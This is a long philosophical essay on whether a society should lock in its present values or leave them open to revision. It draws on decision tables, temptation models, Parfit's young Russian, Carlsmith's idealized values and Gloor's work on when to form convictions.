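The table scores each way of life by the tastes of the people who will live it. A society that used only its present values would get a different result. Using later tastes is natural for the diner, who will eat the meal herself, but a society needs a reason to satisfy tastes it may not share. Its members might think that later people have a right to decide for themselves, or might care how well later people's lives go from those people's own point of view. Neither reason requires the society to satisfy every taste. If Y were a cruel way of life, the society could refuse to count Y's score of 9.

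The options also have to survive. If leaving the question open risks losing both ways of life, an outcome worth 0, openness is better than fixing X only if that risk is below one in three. Sometimes waiting destroys an option. A community that postpones deciding whether to save a language may find that its last speakers have died. In such cases people have to act early to keep the future open, for example by paying for schools that teach the language.

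Finally, later people have to be free to choose, because having both X and Y available might do them no good if a dictator chose for them. Their tastes must also not depend too much on the earlier decision. The example treats tastes as largely independent of what the society does, but people who grow up with X will often come to prefer it. If fixing X raised the chance that they prefer it from 0.6 to 0.8, fixing it would score 8.2, and openness would be worth only 1.4 more.

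If a government could fix X and also design everyone to value it at 10, fixing X would score 10, higher than openness. This is a flawed way to justify fixing X, but the formula doesn't show why, because it ignores how people come by their tastes. The example of the woman who wants to grow does show why. She wants to develop her values by learning and reflecting, and would object to a government that installed them. Once governments can shape what people want, the economic argument therefore needs the third step, or some other reason to care about how values form.

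### Fixing a process instead of an outcome

MacAskill's recent writing is largely about how to make these conditions hold. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes that humanity aim for a good intermediate state instead of an ideal society. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, he thinks a society that doesn't know where it should end up can try to avoid catastrophes, preserve a wide range of possible futures and help people reflect on their values. He points out that past utopias often look terrible to later readers, and expects ours to look no better. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that, as a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and AI systems would look like.

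In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet. He also favors spreading power widely, because he thinks people usually reflect better when others can push back, and someone with total power would hear little criticism. If he is right, extra time for reflection would be worth much less under a dictator.

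MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill says that leaving the final terms open helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But governments may find it harder to compromise about values than about satellites.

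An expiry date on a law would not help citizens designed to approve of that law, because they would renew it every time. MacAskill would also like to delay decisions about who owns resources in space, and to slow the development of AI if it becomes very rapid. A country that slowed its AI development might fall behind a rival that did not, and the rival might then make its own values permanent. He thinks governments might still agree to go slower, since few leaders would want their economies to double every six months.

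Keeping options open also requires some rules that are hard to change. MacAskill's proposal includes enough stability that people cannot easily overturn the arrangements that protect reflection. He compares his approach to the convention that wrote the American Constitution, which he says locked in a deliberative process that allowed for experiments, without locking in a particular outcome. Such a process is unlikely to be neutral. A religious community that considers doubt a sin would see a permanent guarantee of free debate as a decision against its way of life. The woman who wants to grow would probably accept that drawback, but she would be imposing some of her present values on people who do not share them.

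## The case that it gives no reason to wait, or a reason to fix values now

Anyone who guarantees permanent free debate already imposes one of her values on later generations, and a critic can ask why she should stop there. She expects later people to care about different things, but if there are no moral truths, their values will be no more correct than today's. Nor will later values have the advantage of suiting the people who hold them better, since every generation's values do that. She therefore seems to have no reason to let values she does not share replace her own.

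The same question comes up for individuals. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone who foresees a change in her preferences should decide only by her current ones or partly defer to the later ones. They consider this especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. A 25-year-old who pledges part of her income for life, for example, may think very differently about good causes at 50.

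The Present Aim Theory, which Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons*, supports the critic. It holds, roughly, that the rational thing for a person to do now is what she wants now. But a review in the London Review of Books, also titled *Reasons and Persons*, points out that the book does not free readers from caring about their future. Parfit later argues that later selves are rather like other people, so neglecting them is immoral even if it is not irrational. The critic would then have to show that the donor may disregard other people as well, which is much harder. An anti-realist can care about other people without believing in moral truths, and most anti-realists presumably do.

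### Scoring the choice by present values

In the earlier example, a society could either fix way of life X or leave both X and Y available. Leaving both available scored 3.2 higher because the scores were based entirely on later people's tastes. Suppose the society instead uses its own values, and rates X at 10 and Y at 2 whatever later people think.

| Decision now | Later people prefer X (probability 0.6) | Later people prefer Y (probability 0.4) | Expected value by present values |
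|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave both open | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |

Openness now loses 3.2, because there is a 0.4 chance that later people will choose a life the present society thinks poor. By present values, leaving the choice open cannot do better than fixing X, which already has the highest score.

A society might give some weight to both sets of values, as Pettigrew gives weight to a person's different selves. If later tastes have weight *w* and present values have the rest, the gain from openness is:

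3.2w − 3.2(1 − w) = 3.2(2w − 1)

If the weight *w* on later tastes is 0.75, openness gains 1.6, and if *w* is 0.25, it loses 1.6. The dispute therefore depends on whether *w* is greater than one half.

The threshold is one half only because of the numbers in the example. Later people who prefer Y value it at 9 and X at 1, so they gain 8 by having Y, while the present society loses 8. If the later people valued Y at 17, they would gain 16, and openness would be better whenever *w* was greater than one third.

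The probability that later people will prefer Y does not affect the threshold, because doubling it would double both what later people stand to gain and what the present society stands to lose. Uncertainty about later tastes can therefore make the decision more important without making openness more attractive to someone who gives those tastes little weight. For someone who gives them no weight, the uncertainty is a reason to hurry, because the less she can predict what her successors will want, the less she can rely on them to choose X.

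There are several replies to her that don't depend on moral truths. Her score of 10 for X may be wrong by her own standards, especially if nobody has lived that way for long. She may also want people's values to keep developing. If she values that at more than 3.2 on the same scale, she should choose openness even though she gives later tastes no weight as such. And she may already care whether her grandchildren can live by their own values, in which case a high *w* is part of her present values.

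These replies work only for people who have such wishes. The critic is right that anti-realism does not make it a mistake to lack them, and someone who cares only that people live according to X has good reason to fix X in place. Even people who expect their values to improve can be reluctant to give them up. Brewer writes in her notes that she approves of moral progress so far and in some sense expects her own values to change for the better, but she is not sure she would wave a wand to acquire her later values today. She suggests that slow change is generally better, and that approving of change in general does not commit anyone to a particular process. She also allows that people may just have bad intuitions about this.

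### Preferring a smaller menu

Kreps's diner can never lose by having more dishes to choose from. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a diner who can. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger by noon. She therefore prefers a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both. In their model, a menu *A* has the value:

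U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), choosing *x* and *y* from *A*

Here u(x) is how much she values a meal when she can commit to it in advance, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The last term is v for the most tempting meal on the menu. She chooses the meal with the highest sum of u and v, and is worse off if that means resisting a more tempting one.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has a value of 10 and no temptation, while the hamburger has a value of 4 and a temptation of 3. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 to her. At the restaurant that serves both, she orders the vegetarian meal, but resisting the hamburger subtracts 3, so the menu is worth 7. If the temptation were 8, she would order the hamburger, and the longer menu would be worth only 4, the same as a menu with only hamburgers.

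Experiments suggest that some people want to restrict their own later choices. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, survey several, including one in which Casari offered people $100 soon or $110 later. About 65 percent made inconsistent choices, taking the $100 when it was close but preferring to wait for the $110 when both payments were further away. Of these people, 61.5 percent committed themselves to the larger payment when doing so was free, and 17.9 percent when it cost $2. In a field experiment by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 28.8 percent of bank customers chose an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set, although it paid no extra interest.

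A founder who wants to fix X could treat her successors' taste for Y as the diner treats her craving. Gul and Pesendorfer also consider a diner who always gives in to temptation. She rates a menu by the meal she will end up eating, but judges that meal by the values she holds in the morning. The score of 6.8 for openness is calculated the same way, with a probability added, because the society predicts what later people will choose and judges the result by its present values.

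The comparison has a serious weakness, because a founder's wish to remove Y does not show whether she would be saving her successors from a craving or overruling their considered judgment. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the diner's preferences do not change between morning and noon, so she would be clearly better off if the hamburger were not on the menu. They contrast this with Strotz's 1955 model, in which the later self has different preferences and the earlier self tries to outmaneuver it. Removing an option is then never a clear improvement, because the later self wanted it. Yet a diner who always gives in to temptation behaves exactly like one whose preferences change.

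If later people have thought carefully about Y and prefer it, the founder cannot justify overruling them by comparing them to the hungry diner. She would have to say that she is entitled to overrule them even when they are thinking clearly.

### The young Russian's promise

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young Russian who makes his wife promise never to let him take back the land he is giving to the peasants. The young man claims the right to overrule a clear-headed later self. Parfit considers whether he is like a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later begging because addiction clouds his judgment. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected an extraordinary temptation. But Parfit supposes that the older Russian's judgment is sound when he tries to release his wife from her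 promise. Such a release would normally free her, so she can consistently think she is still bound only if she believes that, in some sense, her husband is no longer the man she made the promise to.

Parfit's view of personal identity allows her to believe this. He compares a person's survival to a nation's, since both depend on continuities that can be stronger or weaker. Just as a historian may say that Medieval England came to an end, the wife may think that a later self has replaced the young man she married. She might then feel that she has obligations to two different people. Parfit says only that his view makes such claims more plausible.

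In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that the young man is not entitled to make this arrangement. On Parfit's view, a person can make promises only for his present self, because a later self is like someone else. But the estates will belong to the later self, so the young man is giving away another self's property. Beck also points out that twenty years would have changed the wife, which should weaken her commitment. And the husband still has many of his memories, projects and character traits, so he should keep some right to release her.

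Beck's objection applies even more clearly to founders, whose successors really are other people. If the distance between founders and later people lets founders ignore later tastes, it also makes it harder to explain why founders may decide how later people live.

The Russian's best defense is that he wants the peasants to have the land for their sake, not because he expects to enjoy being poor. His later self's enjoyment of the estates would be a weak reason to take the land from them. Someone who wants a permanent ban on slavery can likewise argue that the ban's value depends on what it does for the people it protects, and that later slaveholders' tastes should count for very little.

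But the Russian knows what he is afraid of. He can describe the cynical landowner he might become, and he restricts only what that man can do with the estates. His later self can still change his religion or his politics. A society that fixed all its values would also guard against changes it cannot describe, including some it might have welcomed. The Russian's example supports commitments against specific changes that people can foresee and reject.

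### Ignorance on both sides

A cautious person might say that unforeseeable changes in values are the ones to avoid. If nobody can evaluate the values later people will hold, she might prefer to keep the values she knows.

But permanently fixed values would also lead to a future nobody can evaluate in advance. Everyone alive grew up in a society whose values could change, so nobody knows what life would be like after generations of fixed values. Some people might find it restful, while others might stop caring about values they could never question, or come to resent them. The people who fix the values also cannot foresee which new situations those values will have to cover, or how people will live after centuries under them.

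An individual would face similar uncertainty if a pill could keep her preferences the same for the rest of her life. If she took it at twenty, she would still have a twenty-year-old's preferences at seventy, after her friends had aged and her career was over. By Paul's definition, taking the pill would not be a transformative experience, because it would not change her core values, but that would not make it easier for her to imagine being seventy with those preferences. Fixing values differs from refusing the vampire's bite, because someone who refused the bite would keep changing in the usual human ways.

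So a rule against choosing what one cannot evaluate would count against both leaving values open to change and fixing them. Since a society has to do one or the other, the rule cannot guide its choice, and ignorance alone is not a reason to prefer either option.

The cautious person can reply that she knows more about a future with fixed values than about an open one. Later people would at least be pursuing aims she understands, whereas in an open future they might pursue almost anything. If she judges by her present values, this is a real advantage of fixing them. But she would also have to express those values in laws, or in instructions to whatever enforces them, and a mistake in the wording might become permanent too. To decide which option is riskier, she has to compare the risk that later people will judge badly with the risk that she will state her own values badly.

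### Whether being able to turn back breaks the tie

A society that leaves its values open can still fix them later, but it cannot reopen the question once it has fixed them permanently. If ignorance counts equally against both options, the chance to learn more before deciding looks like a good reason to wait.

The Russian shows why this reason does not persuade everyone. He could wait until he inherits the land before deciding whether to give it away. He would still have every option, but by then he would probably no longer want to give the land away. Being able to choose later is valuable to him only if he trusts his later self to make the choice.

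Suppose that X, in the example above, might disappoint even by the standards of the people who favor it now, and would then be worth 0 to everyone. If the society has left the question open, later people will discover this and choose Y, which is worth 2 by present values. If X does not disappoint, the scores are as before. A society that gives no weight to later tastes should then leave the question open only if the chance that X will disappoint is greater than about 62 percent. It must be very doubtful about X before the ability to turn back outweighs the risk that later people will choose Y for reasons of their own.

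A society that instead gives equal weight to present and later values has no reason to prefer either option until it considers the possible disappointment. Even a small chance of discovering that X was a mistake is then enough to favor openness, because openness lets the society turn back. This may not persuade people who give most of the weight to present values.

People who fear drift can also commit themselves for a limited time. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe Save More Tomorrow, a program in which employees commit part of their next pay rise to retirement savings. Of those offered it, 78 percent joined, and 80 percent of those who joined stayed in through at least four rises. The locked savings accounts opened when the customer reached her target date or amount, and the diner who avoids hamburgers today can eat one tomorrow. The experiments show that people want help carrying out plans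 over days or years, but they are poor evidence that people want to be permanently unable to change their minds.

### Deciding for people who come later

A woman who emigrates will have to live with the values she acquires, so ordinary prudence gives her some reason to consider them. Founders who settle their society's values for centuries will be dead for most of that time, so if they give weight to the tastes of later generations, their reason has to be concern for other people.

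The founders' own experience also matters less. One difficulty Sebo and Paul identify is that when a chooser's experience is part of the outcome she has to evaluate, she cannot make a well-supported prediction of its value. Founders will not experience most of the outcome, so they do not need to imagine how they would like it, but they still have to explain what entitles them to decide for those who will.

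Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when one person may interfere in another's transformative choice. In one example, Jill has won a scholarship to a distant university, and her childhood sweetheart Jack, who hopes to stay in their village, considers trying to stop her from going. Akhlaghi rejects the view that Jack may interfere whenever this would be in Jill's best interests, because nobody knows what her interests will be after university, and it would be arbitrary to favor either her present or her future interests.

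He proposes instead that Jill has a moral right to decide for herself whether to discover who she will become. He bases this right on the value of helping to shape who we become, so it is stronger for choices that are likely to change a person more. It protects her decision to go to university more strongly than a decision to try her first cheeseburger. Other moral reasons can outweigh the right, as when someone wants to go on a killing spree to find out who he would become.

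The right seems to favor openness, because a regime that fixed values would prevent later people from making many such choices. But Akhlaghi describes a right over choices that a person actually faces. A regime might ensure that nobody ever faced them, for example by keeping universities from teaching anything unsettling, and then it would never have to stop someone like Jill from leaving her village. That hardly seems better than stopping her, but to condemn it Akhlaghi would need to extend the right to include having such choices in the first place.

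The right itself is also disputed. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) argues that Akhlaghi's account does no better than its rivals at dealing with ignorance. This criticism seems fair, because if the strength of Jill's right depends on how much university is likely to change her, Jack has to predict the change to know how strong his reason for interfering must be.

People who do not want to change can claim a similar right. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that a person is entitled to affirm who she has been by declining a transformative experience, even if it would make her better off. If a man takes a job in a very different culture, Silver thinks it would be wrong of him to expect his wife to come, and more wrong the more the move would change her. Like Akhlaghi, Silver bases the right on a person's authorship of her own life, and he accepts that the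 two rights may be parts of a more general one. Authorship, like ignorance, seems to support both sides equally.

It supports them equally only if each person decides for herself. Silver's right allows the founders to remain as they are, but it does not entitle them to keep their grandchildren the same. He accepts that people who have not yet made autonomous decisions cannot claim this right, because they have no earlier decisions to affirm. A newborn has not chosen X, so the founders cannot claim to be protecting what she has made of herself. She might choose X when she grows up, and she would then have a right to keep to it.

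An open society can also override Silver's right. A religious minority might be free to keep its beliefs but find that its language, its schools and the jobs open to its children have changed. Its members never agreed to this, just as the unborn cannot agree to live under fixed values, so lack of consent is an objection to both arrangements. But an open society at least lets people born into it try to change it once they are old enough to disagree, which permanently fixed values would not allow.

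### Whether a society can wait at all

So far, openness has meant keeping present options available while people think. Some advocates have imagined a very long pause for this purpose. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a description of a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilization would try to work out what is ultimately of value, possibly before making any irreversible decision as important as whether to spread to other stars. The economist Robin Hanson attacks the idea in a blog post, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), and quotes proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

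He argues that large and practically irreversible changes are a normal part of history. People make many small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades these can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would have to control people far more closely than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People might get used to a world in which little changed except philosophical debate, and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and a pause intended to prevent lock-in might become permanent.

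A defender could reply that a society can reflect without stopping everything else. It could allow most changes and prohibit only those that nobody could ever undo. But people could undo almost anything short of extinction with enough effort, so the defender would have to say how hard a change must be to reverse before it counts as irreversible. A low threshold would require the intrusive government that Hanson describes, while a high one might let society become very different before anyone finishes reflecting.

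Hanson's criticism shows that a society cannot keep all its options merely by postponing a decision. It does not support fixing values now, because preventing values from changing for centuries would also require a great deal of control.

*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the objection that people cannot first make humanity safe and only then start deciding what to value. Measures that reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe often limit later moral choices. For example, a government able to inspect every laboratory for dangerous viruses might also be able to suppress opinions it disliked.

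Much of what changes while a society waits will have little to do with reflection, and people who want to respect their successors' considered judgment may care far less about tastes that came from advertising or fear. Suppose the society gives later tastes a weight of 0.7 if people formed them by reflecting and 0.2 if they did not. If later people come to prefer Y by reflecting, openness is worth 3.2 more than fixing X. If they drift into preferring Y, openness is worth 4.8 less. Openness is therefore better only if there is more than a 60 percent chance that a later preference for Y would come from reflection. A society that expects a lower chance could fix X, but it could also try to raise the chance, for example by protecting its schools and newspapers from whoever is in power.

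## Whether reflection can be trusted when it changes the one who reflects

A society that gives extra weight to tastes people form by reflecting assumes that reflection deserves more trust than advertising or fear. Defenders of openness usually agree, because they see reflection as a way to find out what people would value if they knew more. But someone who reflected for long enough, with enough help, might end up as different from her present self as the vampire is from the human. Waiting to reflect would then be another choice to become a person she cannot assess in advance, and a critic could ask why she should prefer that to keeping her current values.

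A moral realist can answer that reflection deserves trust to the extent that it reliably leads to the truth. Philosophers disagree about how reliable it is. Hilary Kornblith has used empirical findings to argue that reflection has much less value than most of them think. Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that this criticism applies only to people who reflect alone and neglects reflection with others. An anti-realist cannot appeal to reliability in the same way. If she appeals to idealised values, she has to say which process produces them.

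### Values that only the changed person understands

Joe Carlsmith examines that problem in his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses a view, similar to Lewis's theory of value, on which what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes she would have after some idealising procedure, such as learning all the relevant facts. Those attitudes are supposed to make a thing valuable for her, not merely detect its value.

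This view lets anti-realists say that people can be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and does not know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows the money could save several lives through a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would donate it. Alfred is mistaken about a fact, but Denny already knows the facts, so it is harder to say whether vivid imagination would correct his values or change them.

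Carlsmith assumes that people have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, many of which conflict, rather than goals written down in one place. Reflection is supposed to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values, but nobody can then compare the result with a separate record of what the person really valued. A machine with its goals written down could make that comparison after acquiring more knowledge, and so check that its goals were still the same.

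The difficulty is greatest when the procedure greatly changes the person. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. In galaxy Joe's ideal world, patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a little like happiness. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he replies that the closest short answer is no.

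Suppose Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same changes. The prospective vampire also knows she would approve afterwards, but she can at least understand why someone might want great strength, while galaxy Joe can offer Carlsmith little more than an analogy.

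Other cases in the essay involve much smaller changes. One novel regularly turns readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He could regard the book as brainwashing or as a more compelling picture of life, and he knows that he would take the second view after reading it. In another case, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to prize it above everything else. The machine affects their brains as travel, good food and love do, only more strongly. Someone who now cares more about other things has to decide whether trying it would inform her or addict her.

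One test is whether the same method could have persuaded people of anything. An audience has little reason to trust an orator who could have convinced it of the opposite. But people also come to love whatever town or family they grow up in, as Carlsmith points out, and few would call that brainwashing. The test would also fail to rule out the novel if it converts readers because of its particular content. The test can rule out crude methods such as drugs and threats, but not much else.

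### Three ways of choosing a procedure

To decide such cases, the altruist needs to know which procedures idealise his values and which replace them. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure and finds fault with each.

The altruist might look for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. Full information seems the best candidate, since someone who knew everything would have nothing more to learn. But such a person would resemble galaxy Joe, and it is unclear why the altruist should defer to him. Carlsmith asks whether a person considering euthanizing a dog should consult a superintelligent being that developed from the dog. The values the altruist reached might also depend on the order in which he learned things. And if facts alone cannot tell him what to want for its own sake, more facts will not settle a conflict between two things he wants for their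 own sake.

An anti-realist could add requirements for reflection, for example that it be calm and empathetic. But then he has to explain why calm reflection is better than passionate reflection, and no fact about the world explains it. He could also borrow standards that work in science, such as a preference for simple theories. Scientists may have good reason to prefer simple theories if the truth is often simple, but an anti-realist has no similar reason to prefer simple values.

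The altruist could instead use whatever procedure he now favors. This fits the anti-realist idea that his standards should be his own, but he may be undecided about procedures too, just as a group that disagrees about how to vote cannot settle the disagreement by voting. This approach also lets meta-preferences override other desires, which Carlsmith and Pettigrew both question. And someone might favor a bad procedure, such as one that fixed her beliefs early and left her permanently deceived. If her preference determines which procedure is right, then choosing that one would not be a mistake.

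A person cannot simply use the procedure for reflection that she would favor if her values were already idealised, because she would first need a procedure for finding out which one that is. Her approval afterwards is not enough to justify the procedure, since a competent brainwasher could secure it. Further checks do not solve the problem. If ten copies of her thought for a thousand years, and ten more checked every step, she could still ask why she had not used a hundred copies and a billion years.

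Carlsmith does not conclude that all values are equally good. Different procedures might lead to similar values, or at least to values that overlap a good deal. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. A society could reject a future full of torture on the same grounds, without knowing which of many better futures it would eventually choose.

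Carlsmith thinks each person must decide which of her possible selves to trust, a choice he compares to creating oneself rather than discovering something. She can treat them as advisers. He imagines a ghost of himself that can visit any time and place but is not much cleverer than he is, which is partly why he trusts it. If the ghost copied itself, altered its mind and founded a civilization, he would defer to it at first, but less and less as its values became harder for him to understand.

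If Carlsmith is right, defenders of openness cannot assume that reflection would reveal what people valued all along. They can still argue that reflection would give people better advice, which is worth having before they do anything permanent.

### Small steps with approval at each one

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people could idealise their values in small steps, with the self at each stage approving the next step. A woman might sleep more, then read some history, then spend a year among people who disagree with her. Each self would be better placed than the last to decide how to continue.

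Christiano had earlier tried to describe an idealising process precisely enough for an AI system to use. *Indirect normativity*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, describes the general approach, which is to specify an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed only that his version was not obviously terrible, and did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

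He thinks small steps help most when people are too busy competing or preventing disasters to think well about values. After a few steps have dealt with the most urgent problems, he expects the method to become much less useful. People would then face hard questions about which further procedures were best, and eventually about what to value. He also accepts that even simple steps involve value judgments. More sleep, for example, might make the woman more patient but less angry about injustice.

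Approving each change beforehand is a better safeguard than being glad of it afterwards. An altruist who knows what the novel does to its readers can decline to open it, however pleased he would be after reading it. But he can decline only the changes he foresees. Even if he foresees each one correctly, he could approve every change and still not approve of their combined result.

Suppose each step replaces a tenth of a person's current concerns. If each step replaces old and recent concerns at the same rate, the share of her original concerns that remains after *n* steps is 0.9ⁿ.

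| Steps taken | Share kept in the latest step | Share of original concerns remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 7 | 90% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

Only about 35 percent of the original concerns remain after ten steps, even though no self gives up more than a tenth of its own, a loss that may seem acceptable given what it learns. The self that approves the tenth step shares only 39 percent of the original concerns, so its approval is weak evidence of what the first self would have thought. To keep 90 percent over ten steps, each step would have to keep about 99 percent.

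The figures do not show that she has changed for the worse. Some of the concerns she lost may have been like Alfred's concern for his robot, and the 35 percent that remain may include everything that mattered most to her. But when she approved the first step, she could not know whether this would be true. Her situation resembles what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, except that she considered every step carefully.

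She could require her original self to approve each step as well. If that self insisted on keeping at least 70 percent of its concerns, she would have to stop after three steps. This would prevent a gradual loss of her values, but it would let her least informed self decide. A fifteen-year-old who followed such a rule might never stop caring so much about what her classmates think.

### When to form convictions

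A person who keeps taking steps also has to decide when she has reflected enough. Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, contrasts two strategies. Someone who reflects conservatively protects some of her opinions from change, which makes them convictions. Someone who reflects open-mindedly tries to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. These strategies are the ends of a spectrum, and he thinks hardly anyone should be at either end.

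Even an open-minded person eventually has to become more conservative, or she will never reach a conclusion. If moral realism were true, the right time would be when she knew enough to see the correct answer. Gloor describes two possibilities under anti-realism. Her idealised values may already be there for her to discover, in which case she would reach the same ones every time she went through the reflection process. Or small differences in the process might lead her to different values or leave her undecided. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and that no moment is uniquely right for forming convictions.

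Gloor argues that a person needs some convictions even to set up her reflection. He imagines a comfortable retreat where she can question a superintelligent adviser and simulate other lives while the outside world stands still. She would have to decide whether to bring friends, who might influence her, or risk loneliness. She would also have to decide whether to enhance her mind, and whether she would still trust the person she became. With no urgent suffering around her, she might become less committed to relieving it. Gloor asks why, if she can make these decisions now, she should not also form convictions about ethics now. She has probably had more practice with moral questions than with designing experiments in virtual reality.

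This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that postponing convictions is neutral, but it does not justify making values permanent. One reader told Gloor that the only way he could see to protect a conviction from later arguments was to avoid hearing them. Gloor replied that he meant something weaker, that a person with a conviction is very confident she will not change her mind but can still do so through a process she endorses. Founders who put their values beyond revision go much further.

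Gloor argues that a person who already has firm convictions can lose something she cares about by deferring to reflection. Parfit's young Russian, for example, could lose his socialism under one procedure when another would have left it intact. Gloor is answering a possible argument that a person should always defer to reflection because she has nothing to lose. According to that argument, if different procedures would lead her to the same values, she should want to know what those values are, and if they would lead her to different values, any result is as good as another.

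Whether ignorance is a reason to keep reflecting depends partly on how settled a person's values are. Gloor thinks ignorance is a good reason for people who have tried to form a view and still feel unsure, or who suspect that they do not yet understand the alternatives. He also thinks a person may protect a conviction early if it matters greatly to her and she doubts that she could guard against unwanted changes while reflecting, but that she should not do so merely because she thinks anti-realism makes it impossible to be wrong about her values.

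### Ideas that capture whoever considers them

Some of those unwanted changes might come from the ideas a person encounters. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and would experience this as a moral discovery. Outsiders might also manipulate someone's reflection to influence her conclusions. A person who set out to study pleasure might spend centuries in simulations of it and forget why she started.

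A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, calls a value system a "trap" if it is both captivating and bad. It is captivating if merely considering it makes a person more than 50 percent likely to adopt it permanently, and bad if it is at most 1 percent as good as the values she would have reached if her reflection had gone perfectly.

People who want to avoid traps have a reason not to explore widely. Suppose one unfamiliar value system in a hundred is a trap, and each trap captures half the people who consider it. If everyone considered a hundred such systems chosen at random, about 39 percent of people would be captured. But people who refused to consider any unfamiliar systems would also miss any good ones.

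Nobody has shown that an idea can be this powerful. The researcher cites Christianity and Islam as evidence that value systems can spread very successfully, but many people consider these religions without converting, and many believers leave. Advanced AI could increase the danger, because someone could use it to test huge numbers of ideas on simulated people and select the most captivating. It could also improve people's defenses, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

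The definition of a trap also depends on knowing what perfect reflection would be, which is the problem Carlsmith could not solve. One reader suggested checking instead whether people could still be persuaded to give up a value system after they had adopted it. This test suits an anti-realist better, since she can apply it without an independent standard of goodness. But it would also count against someone who could never be persuaded to give up their opposition to slavery.

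One reader proposed, as a safeguard, listening only to value systems that require their followers to keep listening to others. This would exclude the simplest traps, but the reader suspected that subtler ones would get through. Another reader suggested letting copies of a person explore a risky idea in a locked room. The original person would read the copies' conclusions only if they passed a lie-detector test about whether they had met anything dangerous. But copies won over by the idea might pass because they sincerely believed it was harmless.

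The researcher suggests using an AI system to simulate how a person would respond to an argument before the person hears it. The system would check whether the simulated person was convinced by following the argument or because the argument exploited something like a security flaw in her brain. This might work for a pattern of flashing pixels that could convince people of anything. To classify the egoist novel, however, the system's designers would have to settle the disputed question of what counts as legitimate persuasion.

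MacAskill has suggested borrowing zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography, which let one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything more. Alice could prove to Bob that her value system had some property they both considered essential, without exposing him to the rest of it. But Bob would have to know which properties to ask for, and a value system could have all of them and still be bad.

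He also suggested having many groups run differently designed processes in separate parts of the universe. If 10 percent of the groups ended with good values, they might trade with the others and get most of what they wanted everywhere. But this would work only if the trapped groups were willing to trade and wanted things compatible with the good values.

Most of these safeguards need technology that does not exist. A simpler precaution is for a few people to explore an unfamiliar way of life while others stay behind and watch how they change. This is a form of the social reflection that Ambardekar thinks critics overlook. Those who stay behind have not been changed by the experience, so they can still ask whether the explorers have learned something or gone wrong, although watching them cannot settle the question.

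### What a person can endorse in advance

A person can endorse a result of reflection in advance if she understands it well enough to judge it by her present values. Alfred could say today that he would not want to worry about the happiness of an unconscious robot. Carlsmith cannot endorse galaxy Joe's world in advance, because he does not understand what would be good about it. The same is true of anyone who cannot list the values she might come to hold.

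A person can endorse a procedure for reflection without knowing where it will lead. She can ask whether it involves deception, whether she will hear from critics and whether she can leave. Voters similarly accept the rules of an election before they know who will win. They agree to abide by the result, but they do not have to think the winner is a good choice.

Carlsmith thinks a person may also change her mind about a procedure because of its result. If she learned that it would make her give up something she cherished, she could count that against the procedure. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject that self.

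He seems right about such an extreme case, but a person who rejected every result she disliked would learn nothing about her values from reflecting. She might do better to name beforehand a few results she would refuse, such as becoming cruel, and accept any others even if they surprised her. She would then be endorsing the procedure with exceptions, which she could explain by her present values.

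The next step is usually easier to endorse, because she knows more about it and can often turn back. She does not have to decide whether to trust a self ten steps away. But a series of acceptable steps can still end somewhere unacceptable, as the numbers above show.

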